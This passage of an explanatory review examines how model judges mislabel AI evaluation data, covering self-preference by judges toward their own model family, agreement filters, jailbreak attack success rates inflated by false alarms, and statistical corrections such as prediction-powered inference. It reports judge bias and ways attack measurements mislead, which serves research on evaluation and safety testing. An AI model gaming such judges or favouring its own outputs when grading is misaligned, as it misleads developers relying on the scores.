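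The writing bias seems to come from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Some of Gemini's texts repeated the same word dozens of times, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning these into normal English. Choosing the most varied quarter of the texts instead of the least varied changed the writing bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude.

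In English, where models write more varied text, the effect was much weaker. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias in the full set-up exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chatbot prompts in English, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and −0.205 for GPT-4.1. So the writing bias is probably a smaller problem for an English safety benchmark than for one in languages the models write poorly.

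### The share that comes from wrong labels

Translations don't have right and wrong labels, so that study says little about stable errors. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied model-made questions with definite answers. They define self-bias in two steps:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of a group of reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-labelled benchmark

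Dividing by the reference models' accuracy adjusts for differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on both benchmarks and a model also scored 60% on the human-labelled one, a self-bias of 0.103 would mean that it scored about 66% on the benchmark it made itself.

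Yuan and colleagues estimated three sources of this bias separately. They estimated the effect of wrong labels by replacing the human labels on human-written questions with the model's own, and the effect of style by having the model reword the human-written questions. They estimated the effect of topic choice by having another model, o3-mini, stand in for people and reword and label the model's questions.

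| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over a group of models, a model matches its own labels at least as often as it matches those of a randomly chosen member of the group. On a single item, though, a model can match another model's labels more often than its own. If a model answers "safe" on 60% of runs, it matches its own earlier label on only 52% of reruns (0.6² + 0.4²), but 60% of its labels match those of a model that always answers "safe". An agreement filter would remove most items of this kind.

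SILENCER is also the name of their remedy. Several models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and see each other's answers before settling on a label. The method then merges their benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results correlate better with the merged results. It needs no human labels. With one method of writing the questions, it had these effects on average self-bias:

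| Benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With reconsidered labels only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| With all three changes to the items | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Also merged, with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Also merged, with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Across all settings, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between the models' scores on the generated and human-labelled benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

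Most of the reduction came from merging, which dilutes each model's advantage because each model wrote and labelled only a fraction of the items. The labels improved little. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues found that label accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose from 87.7% to 89.2%. Merging makes the comparison between the contributing models fairer, but errors they all share remain in the benchmark and could still disadvantage a more accurate model that did not contribute.

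### Similar models also benefit

Leaving the labelling model out of the ranking is a simple precaution, but models that make similar mistakes would still benefit. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate:

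similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa has the same form, but here the expected agreement comes from the two models' accuracies. For two labels and models with accuracies *a* and *b*, it is

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on two-option questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full measure, called CAPA, also handles questions with more than two options, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that the models give to each option.

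Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The researchers calculated similarity and accuracy from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

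Across the models, a judge's scores correlated with similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models both resemble good judges and deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Some of the remaining correlation may also reflect answer quality, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the quality of free-text answers. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation.

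The preference extended beyond models from the same family. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, drops any judge from the same company as the model being scored. This prevents bias towards the judge's own family, but not towards similar models from other companies.

### A perfect model against a copy of the labelling model

The earlier example with three kinds of item shows how large the effect could be after an agreement filter. Keeping only the items that received the same label in all five runs left a dataset in which 88.6% of the labels were correct. Suppose a developer uses this dataset to test two models, one that is always right and one that is a copy of the labelling model.

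| Kind of item | Share of retained items | Points for the always-right model | Points for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 88.2% | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| Coin toss | 0.8% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nearly always wrong | 11.0% | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| All items | 100% | 88.6 | 97.6 |

The always-right model scores only where the label is correct. The copy matches the label 98% of the time on the first and third kinds of item and half the time on the coin tosses:

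0.98 × (0.882 + 0.110) + 0.5 × 0.008 ≈ 0.976

The copy therefore scores nine points higher than a perfect model, although it answers only 87% of the retained items correctly. On Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, the copy scores about 0.89 against the labels and the perfect model scores exactly zero.

The calculation assumes that the copy gives each answer with the same probability as the labelling model, and so shares all its stable errors. This is realistic when a developer tests the labelling model itself under similar instructions. A newer version or a related model would share fewer errors and gain less.

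Filtering improves the labels in this example but makes the comparison slightly less fair. Without the filter, and with labels from a single run, the perfect model would score 83.6% and the copy 91.5%, a gap of 7.9 points, compared with nine with filtering.

### Whether the ranking survives

A developer might accept inflated scores if they inflate every model equally, because a constant bias leaves the ranking intact. In the example, this would require all the tested models to share the same proportion of the labelling model's stable errors. Call that proportion *s*, and suppose that the models behave like the labelling model on all other items. Then

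measured score − true accuracy = 0.110 × (2s − 1)

A model that shares 20% of the stable errors has a true accuracy of 95.7% but scores 89.0%. A model that shares 70% of them has a lower true accuracy, 90.1%, but scores 94.6%, more than five points above the first model.

In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues graded the models on a leaderboard using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key. Models less accurate than the grader generally scored too high, especially those from the grader's company. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the grader got wrong.

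The objection is stronger when models differ greatly in quality. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude ranked three weaker open models consistently, with little bias apart from GPT-4.1's treatment of one Qwen model.

There is also evidence that judges often reward other models' wrong answers about as readily as their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a judge chose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one from another model. The control replaced the judge's answer with a wrong or inferior one from a third model. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On a set of general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62% of the time, only 19 percentage points more often than it picked another model's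 wrong answer.

This suggests that most of the apparent favouritism comes from judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones on questions they got wrong themselves. The bias therefore affects models that fail on the same questions more evenly, but a model that gets those questions right can still be disadvantaged.

### Evidence from safety judgments

The results so far come from translation, mathematics, general knowledge and similar tasks, so they apply to safety labels only by inference. The nine-point gap is a calculation, and none of these studies tested a labelling model on safety items that had passed an agreement filter. But some studies have looked for self-preference when models grade the safety of responses.

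The clearest result comes from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to 500 prompts that pose risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 served as judges and were also among the models tested. An analysis of 7,489 verdicts, adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, found that judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. The estimated effect was −0.350 in log-odds, which means the odds of that verdict were about 30% lower.

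This would lower a response's chance of failing from 33% to about 26%. Kimi K2, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failure rates between 31.9% and 33.6% in the main results, so a single judge from one of those families could have changed their order. The effect is small compared with the gap between Claude Opus 4.6, which failed on 7% of prompts, and GPT-5.4, which failed on 58%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed the same after they corrected for the preference, and that Claude still had a low failure rate when they removed it from the panel of judges.

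*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbot conversations, reports a larger difference. A Gemini judge gave its own responses an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same responses 3.16. But the Gemini judge was lenient in general. It flagged failures in 9.7% of conversation turns about a crisis, compared with 30.8% for Claude, so self-preference probably explains only part of the gap.

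*K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific assistants, gives a formula that measures how much a judge favours itself. It takes the difference between the judge's average score for itself and its average score for other models, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores. The result doesn't rise if a judge gives every model high marks, or if all the judges consider that model good.

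Another safety study, *MHSafeEval* (2026), found no such preference. It had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge whether simulated counsellors' replies were harmful. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5, so the rates gave no sign that judges favoured models from their own family. However, agreement rates do not show which judge was more lenient when they disagreed, so this test could miss a modest preference.

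Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect.

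## Attack success rates recalculated with human labels

Researchers often measure a model's resistance to misuse by the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that a judge, usually another language model, counts as successful. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the rate is too high, and an attack that produces many such replies looks stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this problem by comparing judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels.

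### The audit

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 (called "behaviours") in HarmBench, a standard test set. They gave these requests to four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, both as plain requests and with four published attack methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored every output, and people labelled only outputs it had classified as harmful.

The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Labellers rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and, in 95% of cases, agreed with them about whether the output was harmful.

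The paper gives the totals as 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The harmful outputs must be the 1,437, because the paper also reports that each higher score on the scale had fewer outputs, so the top three scores, which count as harmful, can make up at most 60% of the labels. People therefore rejected nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's judgments that these outputs were harmful. That share depends on the mix of attacks and models that the researchers happened to label, so it is not StrongREJECT's general error rate.

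They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and tested model, which means guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy also varied with the attack and tested model. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless could not fix this, since one judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, depending on the attack. The average of the judges' scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings either.

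### Why a validated judge can fail

These judges had matched people well in earlier tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes their weaker agreement on the outputs of attacked models to three differences from those tests. Attacks can distort a model's writing, each tested model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

A judge's flags are also less reliable when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. In a validation set that is half harmful, 95% of the outputs it flags are harmful. If an attack succeeds on only 1% of its attempts, that figure falls to 15% for the same judge. One of the attacks in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives even an accurate judge many chances to flag a harmless output by mistake.

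The near-chance accuracy applies only to outputs that one judge had already labelled harmful. Other judges probably respond to similar cues, so this group contains unusually many replies that they would also misjudge. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right on 98% of the outputs that StrongREJECT labels safe and 55% of those it labels harmful. If StrongREJECT labels nine outputs in ten safe, the judge's overall accuracy is about 94%. The judge can therefore do well in validation and still be near chance on the outputs labelled harmful. Its accuracy on those outputs matters more for attack success rates, which depend mostly on the outputs that judges flag.

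*SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that take audio input, had people label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdict. Its judge did much better in this check, which covered both kinds of verdict.

| Human label | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's labels matched the human labels on 90.8% of the responses, and 81% of the responses it labelled unsafe were unsafe. As in the audit, nearly all its errors were false alarms, but it made far fewer of them.

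The evaluator for a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, falls between these cases. It missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The paper says that attacked models' responses are harder for both people and models to judge, especially when they are encoded or written as a story. The human labels are also imperfect, because only one person labelled each response, except for 40 used in a trial with nine reviewers.

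Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own results. An evaluator that flags 37.9% of harmless responses would flag 37.9% of all responses even if every one were harmless, but the benchmark reports only 11.1% as unsafe without attacks and 18.7% with them. Correcting these rates with the error figures would therefore give a negative number of harmful responses. The 859 responses used to measure the errors must have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals.

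### Correcting the rate for false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates with the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 80% and another has 50%. If the judge's precision is 25% for the first attack and 60% for the second, the corrected rates are 20% and 30%, and the order reverses. In the paper's main example, the attack that makes the most attempts similarly had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. The correction also lowered the rates of several other attacks considerably.

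The reversal depends on what counts as success. Many evaluations stop at the first output the judge flags, and precision then gives the chance that this output is harmful. An attacker could continue past that output. At a precision of 22%, if errors were independent, five flagged outputs would include at least one that is harmful 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵). The errors probably aren't independent, because a request that produces one false alarm is likely to produce more, so the real chance is lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request for this reason. An attack that ranks last on the corrected measure may still succeed often if the attacker continues past the false alarms.

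Precision also has to come from the same attack and tested model as the success rate being recalculated. The audit has at least 105 labels for every combination, so a precision of 22% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This margin is small enough to detect a badly inflated success rate but too large to rank two attacks with similar success rates.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still misstate the difference between their attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless outputs from the first system, compared with 90% and 30% from the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely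 from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these errors separately for each system and each attack, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

### Harm that the first judge missed

The human labellers did not read the outputs that StrongREJECT had labelled safe. The researchers expected almost all of them to be refusals or irrelevant text, and reading them would have used up the labelling budget. Skipping them is reasonable for measuring precision, but the corrected rates therefore subtract false positives without adding the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. With thousands of attempts per request, even a small miss rate could matter. If one in a thousand of 9,900 outputs labelled safe were harmful,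 StrongREJECT would have missed about ten successful attacks on a single request.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows that such misses exist and that judges share them. It tested Jev, one of the decision models discussed earlier, on responses with human labels. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93, and it raised no false alarms at that level. Two other safety classifiers confidently missed 15 and 16 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the errors were independent. On a separate group of ten confident misses from training runs, even the strongest general-purpose model caught at most one.

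Updating the judge would not have exposed these errors. A newer version of Jev gave the same verdict as the old one on 98% to 99% of items and still had 29 confident misses. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it left 63% of all responses below the threshold.

### ReliableBench

The audit also tested whether agreement between judges identifies the behaviours they judge well. For each output, it calculated a concordance score from *p*, the share of judges that call the output harmful:

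concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, concordance is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. Average concordance for a behaviour did not reliably predict accuracy. On several behaviours, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

The judges also tended to be wrong on the same outputs. When the other three judges were all wrong, the accuracy of the three judges mentioned above fell to between 17% and 30%.

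The researchers offer ReliableBench as a more dependable test set. They ranked the 100 behaviours by how often the judges matched the human labels and kept the top 41. They describe the set as having strong agreement between judges, but they selected it by accuracy, which is the better criterion given the result above. The judges' average accuracy on these 41 behaviours was 70%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption, so the gain was either 13 or 17 percentage points.

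Part of that gain is probably luck. The researchers used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the improvement, so behaviours on which the judges happened to do well were more likely to be chosen. Even if all 100 behaviours were equally hard to judge, picking the best 41 based on about 27 outputs each, as in the balanced sample, would appear to raise accuracy by roughly four to nine points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. The researchers did check that the chosen behaviours were easier across different attacks and tested models, but measuring the true gain would require new labels.

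Even a judge that scores 70% misclassifies three in ten outputs when half of them are harmful, so ReliableBench reduces the need for human labels less than its name suggests.

Results on ReliableBench don't represent the full set of harms. The judges' accuracy differed between kinds of harm, so selecting the behaviours that are easiest to judge is likely to change the mix. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 20% of the 41 selected behaviours and 60% of the other 59. Its success rate on the full set is about 44%, but a perfect judge using ReliableBench would report 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that current evaluations may already favour harms that judges find easy to classify and overlook subtler ones. A benchmark made only of the easy ones increases this bias. ReliableBench is better suited to quick comparisons of attacks on those 41 behaviours, supplemented by human labels for a sample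 of the other 59.

### One safety patch and three judges

The choice of judge can also determine whether a safety measure appears to work. *Safety Direction Adapter*, a November 2026 study of a safety patch for modified models, bases its main results on the majority verdict of Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It also reports the results when each judge scores the same responses alone, and when only the responses on which all three agree are counted. The table shows the patch's effect on a 100-point safety score, with positive numbers meaning fewer harmful replies.

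| Base of the tested models | Majority | Qwen alone | Llama alone | Gemma alone | Unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +14.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 | −0.7 |

Five of the twelve single-judge results are negative, although two are practically zero. The comparison is cleanest in the last two rows, because in the first two the single-judge and unanimous columns leave out three tested models that the majority column includes. A patch that seemed to slightly help models built on Llama-3.1-8B seems to harm them when Llama-3.1-8B is the only judge.

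The rule for combining votes matters as much as the choice of judges. The gain in the first row rose from 8.5 to 26.6 points when one judge calling a response a refusal was enough to count it as safe.

The last column shows that an agreement filter would keep about 61,800 of the 275,966 patched responses with three votes, or 22%. Three judges picking between two labels at random would all agree 25% of the time, slightly more often than these judges did. Some of the disagreement seems to come from unusable answers. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges gave different answers on about 6% of the responses, which would be impossible if every answer were one of the two labels.

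Filtering would also change the study's conclusions. For models based on Qwen3.5-27B, a 5.6-point safety gain becomes a 0.7-point loss. The study's overall score averages safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability. It changes from a gain to a loss for two of the four groups (+2.3 to −1.2 and +0.6 to −1.3).

The researchers compared the majority labels with those of an outside model judge on a smaller sample of 240 responses from each of four test sets. This sample shows which prompts the filter would mostly drop.

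| Test set | Unanimous (retained) | Outside judge agrees, unanimous labels | Outside judge agrees, split labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 144 (60%) | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Harmful requests | 84 (35%) | 90.5% | 71.1% |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 28 (12%) | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 19 (8%) | 68.4% | 67.4% |

Knowledge questions make up a quarter of this sample but would make up just over half of what the filter kept. The filter would discard 92% of the responses to harmless requests that sound risky, which test for excessive caution, and 88% of the responses about cybersecurity misuse. Unanimity was a good sign that a label was reliable on the knowledge questions and the harmful requests. On cybersecurity, the outside judge rejected 17 of the 28 unanimous labels. This is a small sample, and without human labels we can't tell whether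 the judge or the labels were right, but the result doesn't support treating those 28 labels as more trustworthy than the rest.

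## Using a human-labelled sample to correct the results

Wrong labels do the most harm when they change a conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science, where researchers use language models to label tweets, news articles and party manifestos. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

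They took 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels from 21 published datasets and had 18 models relabel the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. With the resulting 13 million labels they tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, then compared the conclusions. A developer checking whether one chatbot gives more unsafe replies than another runs the same kind of test.

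The study's measure of risk averages two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and showed the opposite difference 4% of the time, for a total error rate of 36%. Averaging 26% and 36% gives GPT-4o a risk of 31%, the lowest of any model tested. The smallest models had a risk of 50%, only slightly better than the 53% for labels picked at random.

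The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying political ideology with some models. On one task, even some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to a wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors are enough to cause this if they fall mostly in one of the two groups being compared. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but size alone helped only a little. The risk for the Llama models fell by only five percentage points between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

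### A hundred human labels or a mixed set

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways to combine human and model labels. People could label a random sample, the items on which the model stated the least confidence, or the items on which a second program predicted an error. The researchers could analyse the human labels alone, fill in the rest of the dataset with model labels, or fill it in and use the human labels to correct the result for the model's errors. Combinations with model labels also needed one of three rules for picking the model.

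With 100 human labels and no model labels, the tests found false effects about 10% of the time. Filling in the rest of the dataset with uncorrected model labels raised this rate to between 30% and 38%, because the analysis treated thousands of flawed labels as certain. One of the two correction methods brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real effects more often than analyses using the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points.

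With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used model labels. Adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk only when human labels were very scarce. How the researchers chose the items for people to label made little difference.

The corrected analysis misses effects partly because 100 labels are too few to reveal a small difference, which an uncorrected analysis only appears to detect. False effects are the greater concern for a developer who wants to announce a safety improvement, but one who is checking whether an update made a chatbot less safe should worry more about missed effects.

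The comparison favours human labels in one respect, because the human samples came from the same labels that defined the right conclusions and so could not contain errors. Baumann and colleagues had also removed items on which annotators disagreed, but a real sample would include such items.

### From an observed rate to a true rate

The simplest correction applies to a single rate, such as the share of a chatbot's outputs that are unsafe. It uses the model judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe outputs it labels unsafe, and its specificity, which is the share of safe outputs it labels safe. Both come from comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

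The rate that the judge reports is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 20% of outputs and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the corrected rate is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. As a check, if 125 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, the judge flags about 112 of those and about 88 of the 875 safe ones, which makes 200, or 20%.

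Unlike the precision correction for attack success rates, this formula also adds back the unsafe outputs that the judge missed. But it is very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity when most outputs are safe. If the judge's specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the same observed rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 6.7%. If the observed rate is lower than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative, as it would be for the MLCommons benchmark.

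### Error rates from retained items only

A judge's error rates on the items that an agreement filter retains do not apply to the items it discards. People may still measure errors only on the retained items, because those make up the finished dataset. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 outputs several times, and its labels agree on 800 of them. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 on those 800. On the other 200, where its first label is used, both are 0.5.

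| Outputs | Number | Unsafe | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 800 | 80 | 112 |
| Discarded | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 212 |

If people label only the retained outputs, the developer will measure both the model's sensitivity and its specificity as 0.95. Using these figures to correct the results for all 1,000 outputs gives a rate of (0.212 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, or 18%, when the true rate is 10%.

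Leaving out the discarded outputs gives the right answer in this example only because the kept and discarded outputs are unsafe at the same rate. If 80 of the 200 discarded outputs were unsafe instead of 20, the true overall rate would be 16%. The judge would still flag about 100 of them, so its labels would not show the change. The human-labelled sample therefore has to include discarded outputs, as in the audits described earlier.

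### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's rate on a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small random sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. People then label 200 other outputs, drawn at random from the same source, and call 26 of them (13%) unsafe. The judge flags 42 of the same 200 (21%). It overstates the rate on this sample by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate for the source is 20% − 8% = 12%.

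The same calculation can start from the human labels. People labelled 13% of the sample unsafe. The judge flagged 21% of the sample but 20% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the outputs in general, so the estimate moves down by one point to 12%. A refined version, PPI++, applies only a fraction of this correction, depending on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. If the judge flagged 23 of the 26 unsafe outputs in the sample, the best fraction is about 0.52 and the estimate is 12.5%.

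Because the human sample is random, the basic estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, even if all its errors are stable. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. However, the correction applies only to the overall rate, so individual outputs keep their original labels, including the incorrect ones.

The choice of formula affects how much the judge's labels help. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a true rate of 12.5%, 200 human labels and an unlimited supply of judge labels, the margins of error are:

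| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined | ±3.4 points |

Here the sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than ignoring the judge, because both error rates must be estimated from the 200 human labels. The formula makes more sense when a larger earlier study has already measured those rates on similar outputs.

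### At most double the human labels

In this example the refined method makes 200 human labels as informative as about 356. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how far such savings can go. If *r* is the correlation between human and judge labels, judge labels can multiply the value of the human ones by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

No other unbiased method can do better when people label a random sample and the method treats the labels as yes-or-no scores. Dorner and colleagues then show that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many outputs it labels.

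This happens because the judge's mistakes are then at least as common as the failures it is supposed to count. The limit is hard to escape in safety testing, where success means giving a safe response. If a chatbot responds safely 99% of the time, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99% of the responses to escape it. With a judge that catches 90% of the unsafe responses and passes 98% of the safe ones, 200 human labels would be only as informative as about 276 without the judge.

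In practice the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. The savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but didn't raise the factor above two for the best tested models. They report that earlier studies rarely gained more than 50%.

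A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could get round this limit and reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Some tasks are easier to judge than to do, and a developer with plenty of data might train a specialised judge.

A judge that usually agrees with people may still not reduce the number of human labels needed, and it may rank models incorrectly. If a chatbot is unsafe 5% of the time, a judge that calls every output safe agrees with people on 95% of outputs but saves no human labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate one model's score by five points and understate another's by five. Without a correction, such a judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than ten points.

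This limit also helps explain why Baumann and colleagues' corrected analyses missed so many effects. After a valid correction, 100 human labels plus 100,000 model labels may give little more information than 200 human labels alone.

### A filter with a tested threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes probably the best form of confidence filter. A judge compares two chatbot answers, and the system accepts its verdict only if its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the system leaves the item undecided. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in that order.

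The system measures confidence by a kind of self-agreement. The judge sees a few verdicts by one human annotator and predicts that person's verdict on the new item. The system repeats this for up to five annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. With GPT-4 as the judge, this method halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people, compared with asking the judge to state its confidence or using the probability of a single verdict.

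Jung and colleagues set the threshold using about 500 human-labelled comparisons, called the calibration set. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge's labels differ from the human labels on the items that pass. From this count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small sample. It then loosens the threshold in small steps until the limit is no longer below the target, and keeps the last threshold for which it was.

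If the user asks for 85% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of an unlucky calibration set, then with a probability of at least 90%, the system's verdicts will match the human majority at an average rate of at least 85% on the items it decides. This guarantee does not cover undecided items. Because the rate is an average, the disagreements could all concern one topic or favour one tested model. Agreement is measured against the majority of annotators, who may themselves be wrong or divided. The guarantee holds only if the calibration items are a random sample of the same kind of items that the system will judge.

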